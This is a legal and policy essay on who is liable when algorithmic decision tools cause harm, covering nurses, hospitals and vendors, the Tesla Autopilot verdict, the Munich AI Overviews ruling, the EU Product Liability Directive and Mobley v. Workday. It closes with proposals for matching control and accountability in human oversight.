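Baum and colleagues suggest another way to divide the work for AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to check each one. A person sets the rules and limits before the agent acts, decides when the agent must hand a matter to a human, and revises the rules after inspecting the results. They argue that this can count as human oversight under Article 14. If a regulator accepted the same argument for a scoring system, the official who sets the threshold could be one of the system's overseers, with her own duties, while the caseworker would still review individual cases.

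The case for separate jobs is stronger on the question of the reviewer's powers. She needs to know where the threshold is and how far the applicant is from it, but she does not need the power to move it. Her review should not necessarily determine whether the law treats the decision as human, because whether she examined the case properly is a separate question from how far the result depended on the score. Under the British and Californian tests, the answer to the first question largely settles the second. The same is true under Article 22 when a court looks only at the reviewer. The SCHUFA ruling shows that a court can ask about the score separately. On that approach, the bank might still have to explain how its software arrived at 57 even if the electrician's loan officer had read every page of his accounts.

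## Who is liable: the user, the employer or the developer?

Even when the law treats a decision as human, a court must determine who pays for the harm it causes. An injured person can often sue the user, the user's employer and the developer, and the court applies a different test to each.

The nurse who received a wrong sepsis alert followed the hospital's protocol and gave a large infusion of fluid to an 80-year-old man with heart failure. He ended up in intensive care. Suppose a court would value his injuries at $300,000.

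### The nurse's negligence

To prove negligence, the patient must show that the nurse owed him a duty of care, that she did less than a reasonably competent nurse would have, and that this caused his injury. Nobody would dispute the duty. On the standard of care, his lawyers would ask an experienced nurse whether the swollen ankles should have made her wait. Her lawyers would point to the protocol, the countdown on the screen, the doctor who did not answer and her eight other patients.

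Following an employer's protocol is good evidence that the nurse took reasonable care, but a court can still find that any competent nurse would have seen that the protocol did not fit this patient. The nurse would probably lose the case if the screen had also shown an instruction to restrict the patient's fluids.

Negligence differs from moral blame because its standard is objective. English courts hold a junior doctor to the standard of the post she fills, however little experience she has. A nurse in her first week could therefore be liable for a mistake that few people would blame her for.

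The standard also changes with technology. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held a tugboat company liable for cargo lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although few tugs carried them at the time. If sepsis software becomes reliable enough, ignoring it may be negligent too. The mock jurors who were hardest on radiologists for disagreeing with a correct AI already seemed to think this way.

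### The hospital's liability

An employer must pay for its employees' negligence in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It is the main reason an injured patient sues the hospital, which has insurance, and seldom tries to collect from a nurse.

The hospital is vicariously liable only if the nurse was negligent. If the court decides that she was right to trust the protocol, she was not negligent, so the patient must show that the hospital itself was. He could argue that it gave one nurse nine patients, never compared the alerts with the final diagnoses and approved a protocol that bypassed the doctor. Fifty wrong alerts a year for patients with heart failure would be strong evidence, and earlier reports from nurses would be stronger.

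The employer's liability varies by occupation. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, and a hospital is not automatically liable for their mistakes. In Germany the state normally pays for an official's mistake and can recover the money from her only if she acted intentionally or with gross negligence. American judges are immune from damages for their judicial decisions, including those based on a faulty risk score.

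If the user had been a claims reviewer who refused the man further treatment, the man's best claim might be for breach of the insurance contract. The surviving claims over nH Predict are of this kind. They depend on what the insurer promised, so the patients do not have to prove that any particular reviewer was careless.

### The vendor's product

The patient could also sue the vendor that developed the software. He could claim both negligence and product liability, which requires a manufacturer to pay for injuries caused by a defective product. Product liability is often strict, so he would not have to prove carelessness. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings. He would argue that the design was defective because the software did not account for heart function, and that the vendor should have warned the hospital about its error rate for these patients.

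American courts disagree about whether software on its own is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score later tested in Dane County, after a man whom a New Jersey court had released before trial allegedly murdered her son. A federal appeals court held that the score was not a product under New Jersey law, partly because it was neither tangible nor sold commercially. This defence would be weaker for the sepsis vendor, which sells its software, and unavailable to a manufacturer that built the same software into an infusion pump.

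### When the last human actor shields the developer

The vendor's other defences concern the nurse. It may argue that she caused the injury by acting on the alert. An intervening cause is an act that follows a defendant's mistake and contributes to the harm. It frees the defendant from liability only if the court finds it so independent or unexpected that it supersedes the original mistake. If an intruder had tampered with the alerts to hurt a patient, the vendor would probably escape liability, unless its security was poor. But the vendor built an alert with a countdown so that nurses would act on it quickly, and it would struggle to argue that the nurse's response was unexpected.

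Research on automation bias weakens the defence further, because a company that knows people tend to follow automated advice should expect some of them to follow bad advice. The vendor would be in a better position if it had told the hospital plainly not to use the alerts for patients with heart failure.

A second defence comes from prescription drug law. Under the learned intermediary rule, which most American states also apply to prescription medical devices, a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risk for him. The rule protects a developer that disclosed a weakness to a professional who then made her own judgement. It also protects a developer whose warning was poor if the doctor says a better one would have changed nothing.

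The learned intermediary rule fails if the warning left out the weakness that caused the harm, and it generally does not protect against a claim that the design itself was defective. It also works poorly when no professional assessed the individual. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a polio vaccine given at a mass clinic, where no doctor had weighed the risk for each person. The sepsis protocol let nurses start an infusion without a doctor, so the vendor would have trouble identifying a learned intermediary. A vendor that advertises faster decisions with less need for review also undermines its later argument that an expert was supposed to review them.

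Apportioning fault reduces the developer's share of the damages but does not eliminate it. Suppose a patient's damages are $300,000, and a jury assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the hospital and its nurse and 40 per cent to the developer. Under several liability, the hospital owes $180,000 and the developer owes $120,000, and if the developer is bankrupt, the patient does not receive the developer's share. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the full $300,000 from either the hospital or the developer, and whichever pays must then try to recover the other's share. American states differ on which rule they use.

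### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida case shows how liability is divided when the last human actor was plainly careless. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

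Tesla blamed the distracted driver, McGee, but Judge Beth Bloom refused to end the case on that ground. According to Stempel (2025), she wrote that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. She also noted that the system's risks might be hard to find in the owner's manual on the car's touchscreen. According to WSHB, a law firm writing from the defence side, she left two questions about the design to the jury: whether ordinary drivers would expect Autopilot to switch on in conditions it was not designed for, and whether Tesla could feasibly have prevented that, for instance by restricting where the system worked.

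In August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the sums Tesla owes, and the rest of the table follows from them.

| $ million | Benavides Leon's estate | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compensation | 59.1 | 70.0 | 129.1 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 39.6 | 46.9 | 86.5 |
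| Tesla's share (33%) | 19.5 | 23.1 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | 200.0 |
| Tesla's total | | | 242.6 |

Florida uses several liability, so Tesla does not owe McGee's $86.5 million share. The plaintiffs had sued him separately and settled (Fortune, 2025), so they will get only what he paid in that settlement towards his share.

More than four-fifths of Tesla's bill is punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues in a brief supporting Tesla that courts should not award such damages against a manufacturer that met industry standards, tried to reduce the risk and was less at fault than somebody else. It also argues that punitive damages should not exceed the compensation. If that means Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, the total would fall to about $85 million.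 Florida's attorney general has asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would bring the total to about $170 million if the court starts from Tesla's share, but it would not reduce the award if the court starts from the full $129.1 million, because three times that amount is far more than the $200 million in punitive damages. The Foundation's limit would reduce the award either way.

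Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber (2026), a business lobby that supports the company.

The verdict is evidence that a developer can be liable for a risk it could have designed out, even when the user is more at fault. But it is one jury's decision about a consumer product. McGee could see the road and could brake, so a developer would find it harder to put 67 per cent of the fault on a nurse who could not see how an alert was produced.

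### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026, when someone searched for a German publisher's name together with the word for "scam", the overview began "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated firms. The first source it cited did not mention the publisher.

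On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating most of these claims. German courts had held search engines liable only after someone notified them of an obvious infringement. The Munich judges did not apply this rule to overviews, which they regarded as Google's own content. According to PPC Land, the court reasoned that Google wrote the overviews in its own words, that they contained claims no source had made, and that the publishers could not sue the cited websites for statements those websites had never published.

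Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that the overview was complete in itself and gave readers no reason to check it. It also thought that Google itself could have compared the overview with its sources. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to verify every answer. A patient whose hospital bought software to save nurses' time could make a similar argument.

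A Georgia court reached the opposite result in 2025 in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a case about false accusations that ChatGPT made against a radio host. The journalist who had asked the question recognised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. The two cases differ in what users actually did, since a reader prevents the harm by checking the answer and rejecting it, not merely by being able to check it.

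The Munich decision is a limited precedent. It is an interim ruling by a regional court, it concerns reputation, and it orders Google to stop publishing claims rather than to pay damages. Google told The Decoder (2026) that the decision was not yet final and repeated that people could verify the answers.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it through the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, so if the hospital were in the EU and had installed its sepsis software in 2025, the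 patient would generally have to rely on the old rules.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning. The patient would argue that people are entitled to expect sepsis software to work for patients with heart failure, who are common in hospitals.

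The manufacturer also remains responsible for as long as it controls the product. Under the 1985 directive, a company could defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The new directive removes this defence if the manufacturer controls the product's software updates and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of one needed for safety. Being able to supply updates counts as control. A provider that replaces a model without notice therefore remains legally responsible for the change. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version.

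The patient must still prove the defect, his injury and the link between them, but he gets help:

- If he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. Judges must limit this to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
- If the vendor does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
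- If the case remains excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, he need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The vendor can rebut each presumption. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless the member state has excluded this defence. That argument would fail here, because comparing 200 alerts with the diagnoses would have revealed the defect.

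Under a provision carried over from 1985, the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when a third party, such as the last human actor, also contributed to the harm. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce it. The nurse is a third party, so the vendor would owe the patient full compensation even if the nurse had been careless, and could then seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. If the same rule had applied in *Benavides*, Tesla would have owed the victims McGee's share as well as its own.

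The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not compensate purely financial loss or discrimination, so the electrician whose bank refused him a loan could not use it. The drafters also stated that information as such is not a product. A vendor might therefore argue that a wrong alert is only information, but that reading would leave much medical software uncovered and seems unlikely to succeed.

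The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a company's breach of duty caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Even if the directive had passed, the loan officer's approval might have put the electrician's claim outside it, because the Commission meant to leave out cases in which a person considered a system's advice and then acted. It reasoned that such harm is no harder than usual to trace to a human.

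### Discrimination law and *Mobley v. Workday*

A practice can be discriminatory even if nobody made an identifiable mistake in any single case. Under American employment law, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or age without adequate justification. The sepsis software showed a similar sort of pattern, since its alerts were wrong far more often for patients with heart failure than for others. It is doubtful that a patient could win a discrimination claim over that pattern, but the law on hiring software is further advanced.

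Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American employment law counts "any agent" of an employer as an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed his disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday. She distinguished Workday's software from a spreadsheet used to filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet would only carry out the employer's own rule.

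Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, defends this theory. An agent normally acts under someone else's control, yet employers cannot inspect Workday's scoring. Chang argues that a right to control is enough, even if the employer never exercises it. An employer can switch off features, audit the results, override a rejection or end the contract. On this view, the vendor is the employer's agent because the employer has nominal control over it, and is worth suing because it has actual control over who gets rejected.

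Recommendations that a recruiter reviews are harder to classify. Chang would treat the vendor as an agent if recruiters could reject its recommendations but almost never did. However, as with SCHUFA's credit scores, a high rate of agreement does not by itself prove that people are following the software.

Workday now argues that people made the hiring decisions. In filings of 10 November 2026 it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of them. It adds that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, the software's effect is harder to prove.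 But most applications fail anyway, so similar accounts from individuals cannot show whether rejection rates differed between the two groups of employers.

The plaintiffs have trouble getting better evidence. In May 2026 a magistrate judge denied them Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it and attorney-client privilege protected it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

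On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin let the applicants' claims against Workday under California's employment law proceed. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that she held a vendor can be directly liable under that law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page records that in July she refused Workday permission to appeal immediately against a separate ruling on age discrimination. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated. Judge Lin will hear argument on 9 March 2027 on whether the applicants can continue as a group.

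The dispute over liability rarely concerns the recruiter who clicked "reject". Federal appeals courts have held that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the main employment discrimination statute, partly to protect people with limited means. Montgomery (2026) points out in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that the employer remains liable whether it built the tool or bought it. The employer also cannot shift liability to the tool itself. Montgomery cites the case of Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements after it misinformed a passenger about a refund. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable.

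### Contracts that move the cost

A court decides who must pay the injured person, and a contract may then shift the cost to someone else. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to a year's fees.

Suppose the hospital pays the patient his $300,000, and the vendor has promised to indemnify the hospital for software defects, with a cap equal to the annual fees of $80,000. The hospital still bears $220,000. If the contract instead requires the hospital to indemnify the vendor for any clinical use of the software, the patient might win his whole claim against the vendor, and the hospital would have to pay it.

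Clauses of the second kind have a long history in medicine. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2009 that suppliers of health record software used "hold harmless" clauses to pass liability to hospitals and clinicians, even when users had followed the supplier's instructions. Suppliers justified these clauses by the learned intermediary rule, so a contract could give them that rule's protection where a court might have refused it.

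Chang regards indemnities as an ordinary way for businesses to share risk, and notes that Workday negotiates them with its customers. That view is reasonable for a large employer with its own lawyers, but a small clinic is more likely to accept the vendor's standard terms, as Cobbe and colleagues describe for customers of AI services. The law firm SGR, in *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, expects *Mobley* to lead to disputes over indemnities and to more claims against employers.

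These clauses bind only the parties that agreed to them, and the patient signed nothing with the vendor. The new European directive also forbids manufacturers from using contracts to limit their liability to injured people. But the clauses still affect safety, because a vendor that can pass every claim to its customers has less reason to spend money fixing its software.

### Losing a licence, a job or one's liberty

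Employers and insurers pay most damages. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied 44 large American police forces in *Police Indemnification* (2014) and found that officers personally paid about 0.02 per cent of the money plaintiffs received in civil rights cases. Police officers do different work from caseworkers and have unusually strong unions, but the result shows how little an employee may have to pay when a court rules against her.

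Nobody can take over a disciplinary or criminal penalty for her in the same way. Even if the hospital settles with the patient, it can still dismiss the nurse, and her professional regulator can suspend her licence. In the United States, malpractice payments made on behalf of a named clinician, but not those made only on the hospital's behalf, also go into a national data bank that hospitals consult when they appoint staff. Whether a settlement names her as a party being paid for can therefore matter more to her than the amount.

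In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught had used the override function on a computerised medicine cabinet and missed several warnings. She said that nurses at the hospital routinely overrode the cabinets because of technical problems. The hospital settled with the family and faced no criminal charge. Vaught lost her licence, and in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She received three years' probation. She made a serious mistake that she could have avoided, but she was punished far more heavily than the hospital.

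Drivers have also faced criminal charges. Uber's safety driver was the only person prosecuted for the Tempe crash, and Marquette Law School reports that a Tesla driver now faces a manslaughter charge over a crash into a house in Texas. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that, in what appears to be the same case, federal investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If so, he had actual control at the decisive moment, and the charge is easier to justify than one against someone who only failed to correct the system.

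Rules that make companies pay can compensate the patient fully without protecting the nurse from discipline or prosecution, because regulators and prosecutors decide those matters separately.

### Should users bear any of the liability?

One argument for holding developers liable comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. That party then has both a motive and the means to prevent the next accident.

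Suppose five of the hospital's 50 wrong alerts for patients with heart failure cause serious injuries each year, and each injury costs $300,000, for a total of $1.5 million. The vendor could add data on heart function for $500,000, or $5,000 for each of its 100 customers. The hospital could have a doctor confirm the 200 alerts for these patients, or the nurses could spend ten more minutes on each of the 2,000 alerts.

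| Measure | Cost to this hospital in the first year | Injuries prevented | Cost per injury prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor adds heart data | $5,000 | 4 of 5 | $1,250 |
| Doctor confirms 200 alerts | $15,000 | 3 of 5 | $5,000 |
| Nurses check every alert for longer | $20,000 | 1 of 5 | $20,000 |

The vendor is the cheapest avoider by a wide margin. But each party's measure alone costs much less than the injuries it prevents, so the hospital and the nurses are not excused just because the vendor's is cheapest. The hospital's check would still be worthwhile after the vendor's measure, since it would prevent 60 per cent of the remaining injury a year, worth $180,000. If the nurses then checked for longer, they would save about $24,000 at a cost of $20,000, before counting the harm to patients whose infections went untreated for an extra ten minutes.

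The strongest argument for leaving some liability with users is that they have information nobody else has. Only the nurse could see the swollen ankles, just as the Allegheny screeners knew what a caller had said. When an error is obvious at the bedside, such as an alert that belongs to another patient, the nurse can prevent harm most easily. Professional duties also protect patients when a system fails in a way no vendor has tested for, and a nurse who could never be liable might stop checking for errors.

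The threat of paying damages is a poor way to secure this care. Her employer will usually pay, so the threat is weak. If she does take it seriously, it may push her towards whichever choice is easier to defend, without helping her tell good alerts from bad ones.

Developers can also fairly object that a vendor that must pay for every misuse may raise its prices or withdraw a product that prevents more harm than it causes. The Washington Legal Foundation makes this argument about driver assistance. The argument is strongest against punitive damages and liability for uses the vendor clearly prohibited, and much weaker against liability for a weakness the vendor could have found by testing its software on an ordinary group of patients.

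A defensible division would make the vendor liable for defects it could have prevented, and the hospital for its protocol and for ordinary mistakes by its staff. The nurse would be personally liable only if she fell far short of the care that her training and the circumstances allowed, for example by starting the infusion after reading an instruction to restrict the man's fluids. German employment law already divides liability similarly between employer and employee. An employee owes her employer nothing for slight negligence, usually part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and normally all of it for gross negligence or intent.

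## How can control and accountability be matched?

Liability rules determine who pays after a decision has done harm. Organisations can address the mismatch between control and accountability earlier, either by giving frontline users enough control to answer for their decisions or by holding the people who already have control accountable. Most rules on human oversight take the first approach, which takes staff time and leaves the system as it is. The second limits the freedom of managers and vendors, who are usually the people choosing between the two approaches.

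### What users need before they can intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor a system, a person must have relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill and willingness, and an available action that does not require too much effort or money. Swedish caseworkers lacked information because their screens did not show the threshold. naviHealth's coordinators could see how a patient was doing and extend his stay, but they said a target made extensions risky for them. A better explanation of the score would have helped the caseworkers but done little for the coordinators.

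Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, which is a harder test than counting overrides. They applied their framework to four uses, including hiring and air traffic control, and found that it exposed unclear responsibilities. They did not measure whether the framework reduced harm, so evidence for particular measures has to come from other sources.

### Time and protection for overrides

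Giving reviewers more time requires more staff. The claims reviewer needs 10 minutes to confirm a recommendation and 30 to overrule it. If she overruled a quarter of her 40 daily files and confirmed the rest, she would work ten hours. To fit the work into eight, her manager would have to cut the quota to 32 files, and the insurer would need a quarter more reviewers to handle the same number of claims.

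Some evidence suggests that the time would help. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) found that people stuck less closely to an AI system's prediction when they had longer to think. When time was limited, it helped to give people more of it, along with an explanation, on cases where the model had low confidence and was wrong. This takes less time than slowing down every case, but it does nothing about errors the model makes with high confidence.

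Grote and colleagues recommend that organisations encourage users to ask for changes to a system and do not punish them for overriding it. This is sensible but largely untested. A promise not to punish overrides means little if a length-of-stay target punishes them indirectly, so the protection has to cover targets and performance reviews.

Protecting overrides also protects bad ones, such as those that widened the racial gap in Kentucky. An employer can limit the harm by comparing a user's overrides as a group with later outcomes, and retraining her if they are usually wrong. It could also ask her to justify a random sample of the recommendations she accepts, so that she sometimes has to defend agreeing too. Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, a rule that Green lists among the practices researchers still need to evaluate.

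### Judging before seeing the score

A user who records her own view before seeing the system's advice cannot simply adopt that advice. Green considers this requirement one of the more promising designs, and it has better experimental support than the other measures. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted AI advice, including deciding first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so an employer that chooses software by how much its staff like it may reject the most useful version.

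Judging a case independently before seeing an algorithm's advice does not necessarily make the decision more accurate. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the tool's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the tool. They took no longer over the task, but a real first judgement would certainly take longer in an office where staff now only glance at the file.

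The design also helps with accountability. Mock jurors were much more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after the AI flagged it. A dated first judgement also shows whether the user had formed her own view. An agency that cannot require one for every case could require one for a random sample.

### A say over thresholds

A benefits office could involve its staff in setting one threshold for everyone instead of letting each caseworker move it. Managers know what an undetected fraud costs, but caseworkers are more likely to know what happens to an honest family whose payments stop for two months.

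An organisation can offer this influence in a form too weak to matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. Staff may therefore be content with a consultation that changes nothing. A better test than their satisfaction is whether the agency can point to a threshold it moved, or kept, because of what caseworkers told it.

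### Reports that developers must answer

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or technicians look for patterns across many cases, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. A user who finds a problem in a part of the system that her overrides don't change can flag it to the people who can fix it.

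Pooled reports can reveal a weakness that no single nurse could notice, such as the sepsis software's errors in patients with heart failure. If the hospital's 50 nurses reported only half of the wrong alerts they received, the hospital would collect 25 reports from 200 alerts for patients with heart failure (12.5 per cent) and 45 from 1,800 alerts for everyone else (2.5 per cent). The difference would still be clear, provided that nurses reported the same share of errors in both groups.

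A reporting form gives the nurse no control if nobody has to read it. A rule could give the vendor 14 days to correct a reported fault, restrict the software's use or explain in writing why it will do neither. If the vendor missed the deadline, the hospital could switch off the affected alerts. In Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, each level of oversight reports to the others, but none has a deadline for replying. The main drawback of a duty to reply is the engineers' time it would take, much of it spent on mistaken reports.

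Staff also need to report facts that the software has no field for. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that bank staff in the study by Lee and colleagues wanted to register exceptions such as a bankruptcy caused by a medical emergency. It also describes a field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić. In that study, having to explain an AI system's answer tended to turn into pressure to accept it when employees could not keep learning from the people they explained decisions to.

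All these measures have limits. Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which can be harder than making a prediction unaided. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. Even a reviewer who corrected every error the system made could not decide whether the agency should be using such a system at all.

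### Institutional oversight

After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the way officers had used it. So did the police chief, who said that "what failed was a horrible investigation". The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated better, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had deployed the system in a largely Black city although it was known to be less accurate on Black faces. The chief had also admitted that it was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

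Under Green's alternative, "institutional oversight", an agency would have to justify an algorithm before using it, in a report showing that it suits the decision. Green would rule out some uses entirely, including police facial recognition. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as judged through rigorous tests and access to its code and training data. A trustworthy algorithm may largely automate a decision that needs little discretion, such as a fixed speeding fine. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In mixed cases, people should mostly decide, using algorithms only as far as research shows a benefit.

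The agency must also produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. This means showing that caseworkers decide better with the tool than they did without it, and that they catch its errors often enough to matter. Stating that a caseworker makes the final decision is not enough. The report is then made public, and the agency may not use the algorithm until a participatory review has approved it.

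The Polish profiling tool would have struggled to get approval, because its untested scores and the quota behind them would have had to be justified in a public report. But the ministry changed the quota after parliament passed the law, so approval before first use is not enough. Any change to a threshold or formula that moves many people into a different category would also need approval.

Institutional oversight helps people with little bargaining power because the burden of proof is on the agency, so a jobseeker does not have to discover the flaw and sue. A vendor that insists on secrecy also loses the sale, at least if the agency applies the rule. The review is the weak point, because the agency writes the report and has more experts than its critics, and voters may approve a tool that treats an unpopular group badly. The proposal also covers only governments, and no public body approves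 a private employer's software in the same way.

The best objection is that human decisions never had to pass such a test. Dutch officials who judged students by how they had arrived at the office did not first prove that their judgement was sound. A demanding approval process could keep a bad manual system in place for years because a better automated one had not been trialled. Green replies that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform its decisions in other ways, which is true, though an agency short of money may do nothing.

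### Shared governance and negotiation

Grote and colleagues want the parties to allocate control and accountability themselves and to revisit the allocation throughout a system's life, because developers and users learn things in operation and the system may change as well. They prefer decentralised governance, in which developers, users and their managers agree on the rules together and share responsibility for enforcing them. Under centralised governance, one company's management sets the rules for everyone else.

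Grote and colleagues contrast two ways of negotiating. In a distributive negotiation, each side treats the other's gain as its own loss, so it tries to keep control and pass accountability on. In an integrative negotiation, both sides look for an arrangement that benefits them. A vendor might agree to show users how close a case is to the decision threshold, because users who understand the system make fewer mistakes and the vendor then faces fewer claims. Integrative negotiation requires each side to share information and understand the other's work. Doctors in one hospital they discuss wanted to know how the developers had established the "ground truth", the answers counted as correct when training and testing a diagnostic tool. Until the doctors knew this, they could not compare the tool's standard with their own.

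Another of their examples is a study by van den Broek, Levina and Sergeeva of a company building a hiring tool. The data scientists needed managers' assessments of existing staff, which managers and employees were reluctant to supply. The human resources team mediated by explaining the legal and ethical limits to the data scientists, arguing for the tool to everyone else and introducing a new company-wide standard for performance evaluations. Much of the resulting agreement consisted of changing how the company assessed people so that the software would have suitable data.

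Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties often get what they want at the expense of weaker ones, and cite Uber's refusal to disclose the algorithms that match and evaluate its drivers. They propose making accountability a shared norm, which regulators can encourage, and hope that strong companies will see the benefit to their reputation. This is the least convincing part of the theory, because a provider with thousands of customers and a contract that disclaims accountability loses little by refusing to negotiate with one bank. The bank's loan officer takes no part in the negotiation, and neither does the decision subject, whose interests the theory considers only indirectly.

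Negotiation works better when the weaker side can refuse. German law gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor staff conduct or performance. A council could use this right to bargain over whether managers may see individual override rates. The right does not cover the software's accuracy or its fairness to applicants.

Institutional oversight is therefore safer where one party is much stronger than the others, and shared governance is more useful for small adjustments after approval. An agency could combine the two by approving a system only if a standing committee of caseworkers, developers and claimants' representatives can see the error reports and send a disputed threshold back for public review.

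### Records that show who had control

Accountability can't be matched to control if nobody can reconstruct who decided what. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues) distinguishes records from a system, which show what it did, from records about it, which show how people commissioned, built and monitored it. The electrician's rating of 57 is a record from the lending software. The minutes of the meeting where the bank set the threshold at 60 are a record about it, and they are better evidence of who controlled the result.

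A signature and a time of approval show who acted last. To show control, a record has to include a choice that someone could have made differently and what that person knew at the time. For a change to a threshold, it should include the old and new values, the date, the reason, the expected effect and who approved it. For a frontline user, it should include what her screen displayed, any judgement she made beforehand, how long she had to decide and her performance targets. Error reports should include the date and content of the reply.

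Keeping such records changes how people work. Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 professionals in 21 countries who built, managed or used algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them called the change positive. Some employees became more careful about documentation. But 23 respondents said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. Chappidi and colleagues call the wider process "accountability capture", in which organisations rearrange work so that it produces records, and people then adapt to being recorded.

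The survey relied on an online panel and on what respondents said about their colleagues, so it cannot show how common evasion is. It does give a reason to be careful about whose actions are recorded. Polish counsellors saw a message that the system registered every change they made, while the public did not know that the ministry had adjusted the formula. Such a log makes the people with the least control more accountable. Similarly, time stamps can prove that a reviewer had only two minutes for a file, but her manager can also use them to discipline her for taking four. An employer could reduce the risk by recording its own choices first and keeping individual timings out of performance reviews.

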